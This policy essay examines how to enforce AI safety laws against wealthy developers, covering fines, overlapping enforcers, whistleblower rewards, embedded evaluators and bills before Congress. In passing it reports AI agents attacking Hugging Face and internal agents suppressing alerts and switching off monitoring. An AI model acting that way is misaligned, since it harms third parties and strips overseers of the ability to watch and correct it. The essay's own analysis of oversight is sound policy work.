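Punishing individuals is the usual answer to both the deterrence trap and the low caps. Coffee pointed out that managers and their company face different risks, so a crime with a 40% chance of detection may look foolish for the company but attractive to a manager with a 50% chance of losing his job if he misses a target. Coffee also cited experiments in which businesspeople made riskier decisions in small groups than alone. AI developers face similar pressures, since a research team may care more about beating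 a rival's release date than about a fine its employer might pay years later.

Coffee thought that serious safety violations almost always came from lower and middle managers, which makes it hard to know whom to punish. Coffee (2022) later supported non-criminal sanctions on a convicted company's whole senior team, to give those managers a reason to watch the people below them. Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman seeks damages and a court order as well as penalties, according to PPC Land. If Altman had to pay personally, the case could worry other executives. But a company can often cover its executives' legal costs, and a company with billions can do so more easily.

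Companies that depend on investors should care a great deal about their reputation and funding. At OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 1% fall would cost its shareholders $12.5 billion, the equivalent of 12,500 maximum fines under SB 53. Yet investors have shown little sign of punishing anyone so far. OpenAI's valuation rose after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Kalshi's rose while it was losing in court. Both companies might have been worth even more without their legal trouble, but their fast growth would make the difference hard to see. Customers may also care less about a developer's accident if it harmed somebody else.

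### Does punishment change behaviour?

Regulators have fined so few AI developers that there is little evidence of how they behave afterwards. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis, writing for NYU Compliance & Enforcement, says recent evidence shows that corporate fines are not very good at preventing misconduct. He would abolish them and have courts order companies to reform. Prosecutors who fear destroying a large employer may also settle for less than deterrence requires. But someone has to check that a company obeys a reform order, and the same shortages of staff and expertise would make that difficult.

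The studies of many firms have mixed results. Banks reported more bad loans under the stricter federal examiners, and because they knew an inspection was coming, this supports Becker's point about certainty. But the companies that gained allies in Congress by luck did not clearly pollute more when their penalties fell, perhaps because the reduction was too small to matter or because the companies did not expect it.

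OpenAI's own record is hard to interpret. It promised safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face, and it may have done so because of publicity and the threat of a lawsuit, or because it was alarmed. In early October, according to Boone's account of the state's complaint, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring. A month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

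If that research is right, part of the problem is that developers don't yet know how to control their models. A fine can persuade a company to spend more on safety or to delay a test, but it can't supply a method that nobody has invented. Shavell's analysis suggests handling this by freeing companies from liability altogether when they take proper care, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful. Someone then has to decide what proper care is, and for the most capable AI models it may sometimes mean postponing the test.

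## What helps enforcement hold up against well-funded companies?

Large penalties don't deter companies if officials don't bring cases. Officials hold back for different reasons, so proposals to strengthen enforcement also differ. An agency that lacks evidence needs informants. If an agency's leaders sympathise with an industry, another enforcer without those sympathies needs to be able to bring cases.

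### Several enforcers

If several bodies can enforce similar rules, a company has to win over all of them. Suppose a state, a federal agency and a private plaintiff each have a 40% chance of pursuing a violation, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Overlapping enforcement protects against capture, elections and staff shortages, unless the same thing happens to all the enforcers at once. Gemini's customers, for example, got their money back after Genesis settled with New York, while the SEC dropped its own case.

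States aren't reliably tougher, since Agarwal and colleagues found that state bank examiners were more lenient than federal ones. Adding enforcers also makes it more likely that an innocent company is sued. If each of the three enforcers has a 5% chance of wrongly suing a firm that obeyed the law, the firm has about a 14% chance of being sued by at least one. With ten enforcers, the chance of pursuing the guilty firm rises to 99%, but the innocent firm's risk rises to 40%. Enforcers can also contradict each other, as when a Michigan court told Kalshi to cancel trades and the CFTC told it to honour them.

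Dividing enforcement among several regulators doesn't help if each has its own set of companies. Under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its European base normally leads the case, so one slow authority can hold up the rest. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) blames slow enforcement on the split among 27 national authorities. The AI Act avoids that problem by letting the European Commission fine model providers directly, but no other regulator can step in if the Commission holds back.

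Private lawsuits add enforcers at little public cost. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports on Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a bill that would help third parties sue AI developers. Plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, so rich defendants attract them. For the same reason, they may bring weak claims in the hope of a settlement and ignore a dangerous test that happened to harm nobody.

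### A secure budget

An agency may fear politicians if it needs a yearly vote for its budget, or fear losing the companies it regulates if their fees fund it. Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela found that US regulators were more lenient towards banks that paid them higher fees. Before the 2008 crisis, banks could change regulators by changing their type of charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. That office got at least 12% of its revenue from a single bank, Washington Mutual.

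Congress tried to avoid both problems when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after the crisis. The bureau draws money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal limit, without a yearly vote. But in February 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter, and in July Congress cut the limit by almost half. Secure funding helps officials who want to enforce the law, but it can't make reluctant officials use it. Critics of the bureau object, with some reason, that voters lose control of an agency that never has to ask Congress for money.

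An AI regulator funded by developers' fees would depend on a handful of companies. Those companies would have less leverage if the law fixed the fee for several years and gave them no choice of regulator. The funding need not be large. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models in the EU by 2030.

### Duties to act, and reasons for not acting

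Congress can also order an agency to act whenever a measurable condition occurs, which leaves fewer decisions to officials who may be nervous or under pressure from lobbyists. A 1991 law requires regulators to restrict a bank when its capital falls below certain levels. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that the law had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund in the 2008 crisis, because a bank's capital tends to fall only after the bank is in serious trouble. Officials could also distort the measure. They let IndyMac backdate capital, which kept the bank in the law's safest category two months before it failed.

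A duty to act can also waste staff time on trivial breaches. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues doubled pollution inspections at some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, choosing the extra visits at random, and found that the factories complied only slightly better. They estimated that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, because officials sent inspectors to the factories they expected to be dirtiest. A duty to sue over every breach of SB 53 might likewise lead California's lawyers to pursue late quarterly summaries and neglect an unsafe test.

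A milder rule lets officials decline to bring a case if they explain why. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), a case about union elections, the Supreme Court required the Secretary of Labor to give a complaining union member written reasons for not suing. In EU competition law, the Commission must explain in a formal decision why it rejects a complaint, and the complainant can challenge that decision in court. If the SEC had published a line about each of the 1,095 matters it closed in a year, researchers could check whether well-funded companies got better treatment.

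Publicity can hurt a company that did nothing wrong, and detailed reasons for not taking action would show other companies which violations an agency tolerates. Publishing the reasons a year later, with the company's size and funding but not its name, would protect innocent companies and still help researchers.

### Officials' investments and later jobs

US law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, although it exempts diversified funds. After they leave, they may never represent anyone in a case they handled personally, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for at least a year. But they can usually take a job in the industry at once. Caroline Pham went straight from the CFTC to a crypto company. Birhane and colleagues note that Cédric O, France's former digital minister, became a shareholder in the AI developer Mistral and one of its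 advisers.

A longer ban on officials joining regulated companies after they leave would address leniency motivated by the hope of a job there. Officials who responded to that hope started fewer enforcement actions and accepted 7.4% less pay to keep the chance of such a job, so agencies might have to raise wages by a similar amount to keep staff after a ban. In AI the cost could be much higher, because most people who understand frontier models could work for a developer and regulators already have too few of them. A ban that covers only companies whose cases the official handled would put off fewer recruits.

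### Insiders who report

Whistleblowers help most when regulators hold back for lack of evidence. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), found that employees exposed 17% of large US corporate frauds, and the SEC 7%. In health care, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Much health care fraud is against the government, and a federal law lets people who expose such fraud collect part of the money the government recovers. Other differences between the industries may explain some of the gap.

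The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. That formula would fail under the AI laws. California can fine a company at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53, so a single fine wouldn't qualify, and even 30% of it would be worth far less than the shares many AI researchers own. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation but offers no reward. A June draft of federal legislation also includes whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

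Rewards also attract bad tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Good tips don't help if officials ignore them, as the SEC did for years when Harry Markopolos warned it about Bernard Madoff's fraud. The law on fraud against the government addresses this by letting whistleblowers sue in the government's name even if the Justice Department declines to take over the case, though the department can still ask a judge to dismiss it.

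### A seat for the public

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group a formal role in enforcement, which they called tripartism. The group would see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the company and have the same right to sue. If an official went easy on the company, the group would know and could bring the case instead. Other groups could compete for the role, so the company would gain little by winning over the group that held it.

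The case for tripartism, which gives public interest groups a seat in negotiations between regulators and companies, rests more on game theory than on data. OpenAI's restructuring suggests what it could change. The groups that petitioned California's attorney general could only write to him while he negotiated with the company. With a seat in the negotiations, they could have seen the terms and objected, before the deal was made, that the nonprofit and the company would have nearly the same board.

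Somebody has to choose the group, though, and developers fund some of the most active campaigners on AI, as Anthropic did with its $40 million gift to Public First. A group with full access would also learn details of security flaws that attackers could use. In Laffont and Tirole's model, environmentalists with their own aims can even help a firm hide information.

### Rivals who report each other

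Competitors often know more about a company than advocates do, and have a stronger motive to report it. *Persuasion in the Political Marketplace* (Barber, Giustiziero and Weschle) models a case in which one firm may break a rule to cut its costs, and a competitor can pay to gather evidence and send it to the regulator. The regulator pursues only violations that it thinks are more likely than not to do serious harm. If it initially puts that chance at 40%, a modest report may be enough to persuade it. If it starts at 5%, the competitor needs much stronger evidence, which usually isn't worth the cost. The model therefore predicts that competitors will report mainly dangerous violations, and will do so more often if they already have contacts at the agency.

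Barber and colleagues tested this on EPA fines of $10,000 or more at about 8,400 US facilities from 2001 to 2013. They had no record of competitors' tips to the EPA, so they used competitors' spending on lobbying the agency as a sign of contact. Among the facilities with the most toxic chemicals, 13.5% were fined in a given year when competitors lobbied heavily, compared with 3.6% when they lobbied little. The gap shrank after the researchers allowed for other differences between firms.

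| Facility's toxic chemicals | Chance of a fine, little lobbying by competitors | Chance of a fine, heavy lobbying by competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| High | 3.0% | 3.8% |

The increase for high-risk facilities could be chance (p = 0.09). Across all facilities, competitors' lobbying had no clear effect on the number of fines, so it may have directed the EPA towards dangerous sites without increasing enforcement overall. That would still help an agency with few staff. The pattern was about twice as strong where a lobbying competitor had a plant within 50 kilometres, which makes sense if neighbours learn more about each other.

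Lobbying by companies outside the industry had no such link with fines, which supports the explanation. But the study can't prove that anyone sent a tip. Barber and colleagues also warn that richer, better-connected firms may gain too much influence over whom the agency pursues. For example, an established company could use complaints to hold back a cheaper newcomer.

AI developers seem well placed to report on each other, since many are in the San Francisco Bay Area, hire each other's staff and train models in similar ways. But some also own parts of each other. Google and Microsoft bought shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. Barber and colleagues think retaliation is rarely a problem because the accused firm can't tell who complained, but in an industry with a handful of firms it could probably guess. A developer that has lost control of its own agents also has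 reason not to draw attention to another developer with the same problem.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside their companies in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

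OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators could help regulators who would otherwise have to accept a developer's own account of an accident. But they can't fine anyone, and they are there because the companies invited them. Even bank examiners, who have legal powers, can grow too close to the banks they supervise. David Beim, a finance professor who reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision in 2009, quoted an employee as saying, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

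Who chooses and pays the evaluators may matter more than which organization they belong to. Factories in Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors. In another experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the president's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If developers choose and pay the auditors themselves, the reports may be unreliable, as they were in Gujarat when factories hired their own auditors.

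### The bills in Congress

Three proposals would give outside evaluation legal force. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none had become law by early December 2026. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
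| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Federal control | No binding safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

Schiff's approach would most change what happens when officials do nothing. If regulators only have the power to block a model, it reaches the public unless somebody acts, as a new event contract does at the CFTC. Under a licensing system, it stays off the market until an official approves it. Understaffing would then delay models instead of letting them through, and a lenient official would have to sign an approval. But delaying a safe model could do harm, and developers would have more reason to pressure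 the officials who sign.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could sue without waiting for a regulator. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people in charge of research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Act's sponsors also promise civil penalties. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt models, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The Secretary is also a presidential appointee whose department exists to promote American business.

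Opinion in Congress has moved towards keeping several enforcers. The June draft, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability", in a statement carried by ArcaMax. In September, ARI and other groups wrote to senators asking for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal law that lets states go further (ARI, 2026). Maloy, who represents Utah, now says the SAFE AI Act leaves room for her state's own safeguards.

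There is still a serious case for one national rulebook. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, backed the original FRONTIER Act because it offered uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Companies that must satisfy fifty legislatures may spend money on lawyers instead of safety, and small developers would find this hardest. So far the conflict between state laws is limited, because those in California, New York and Illinois all deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

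Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model, and would apply only to risks on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. The original FRONTIER Act used similar numbers to define catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). With a threshold that high, officials could end up arguing about whether a case qualifies, as California did over Hugging Face.

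### Clear rules before lawsuits

More enforcement isn't always better. Critics of "regulation by enforcement" argue that a company should be able to find out what the law requires before an agency sues it. Where a rule is vague, extra enforcers, duties to sue and rewards for informants could make matters worse by producing more cases before anyone has settled what the rule means. These measures can also bind officials to decisions that voters have rejected. If the SEC had been required to continue its crypto registration cases in 2025, Peirce and Uyeda would have had to pursue legal theories they had opposed for years.

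The objection is much stronger for some rules than for others. No developer needs new guidance to know that it mustn't lie about its safeguards or hide subpoenaed evidence. It is harder to know how to isolate a test of a model that can find unknown software flaws, and a company could reasonably ask for guidance on that before it faces a fine. But companies can also use the delay to weaken the rules, as they did with SB 53.

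Regulators could pursue deception immediately but give companies time to comply with new technical duties. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, for example, took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. The delay gave developers time to prepare, but it also meant they had little to fear that year if they didn't comply.
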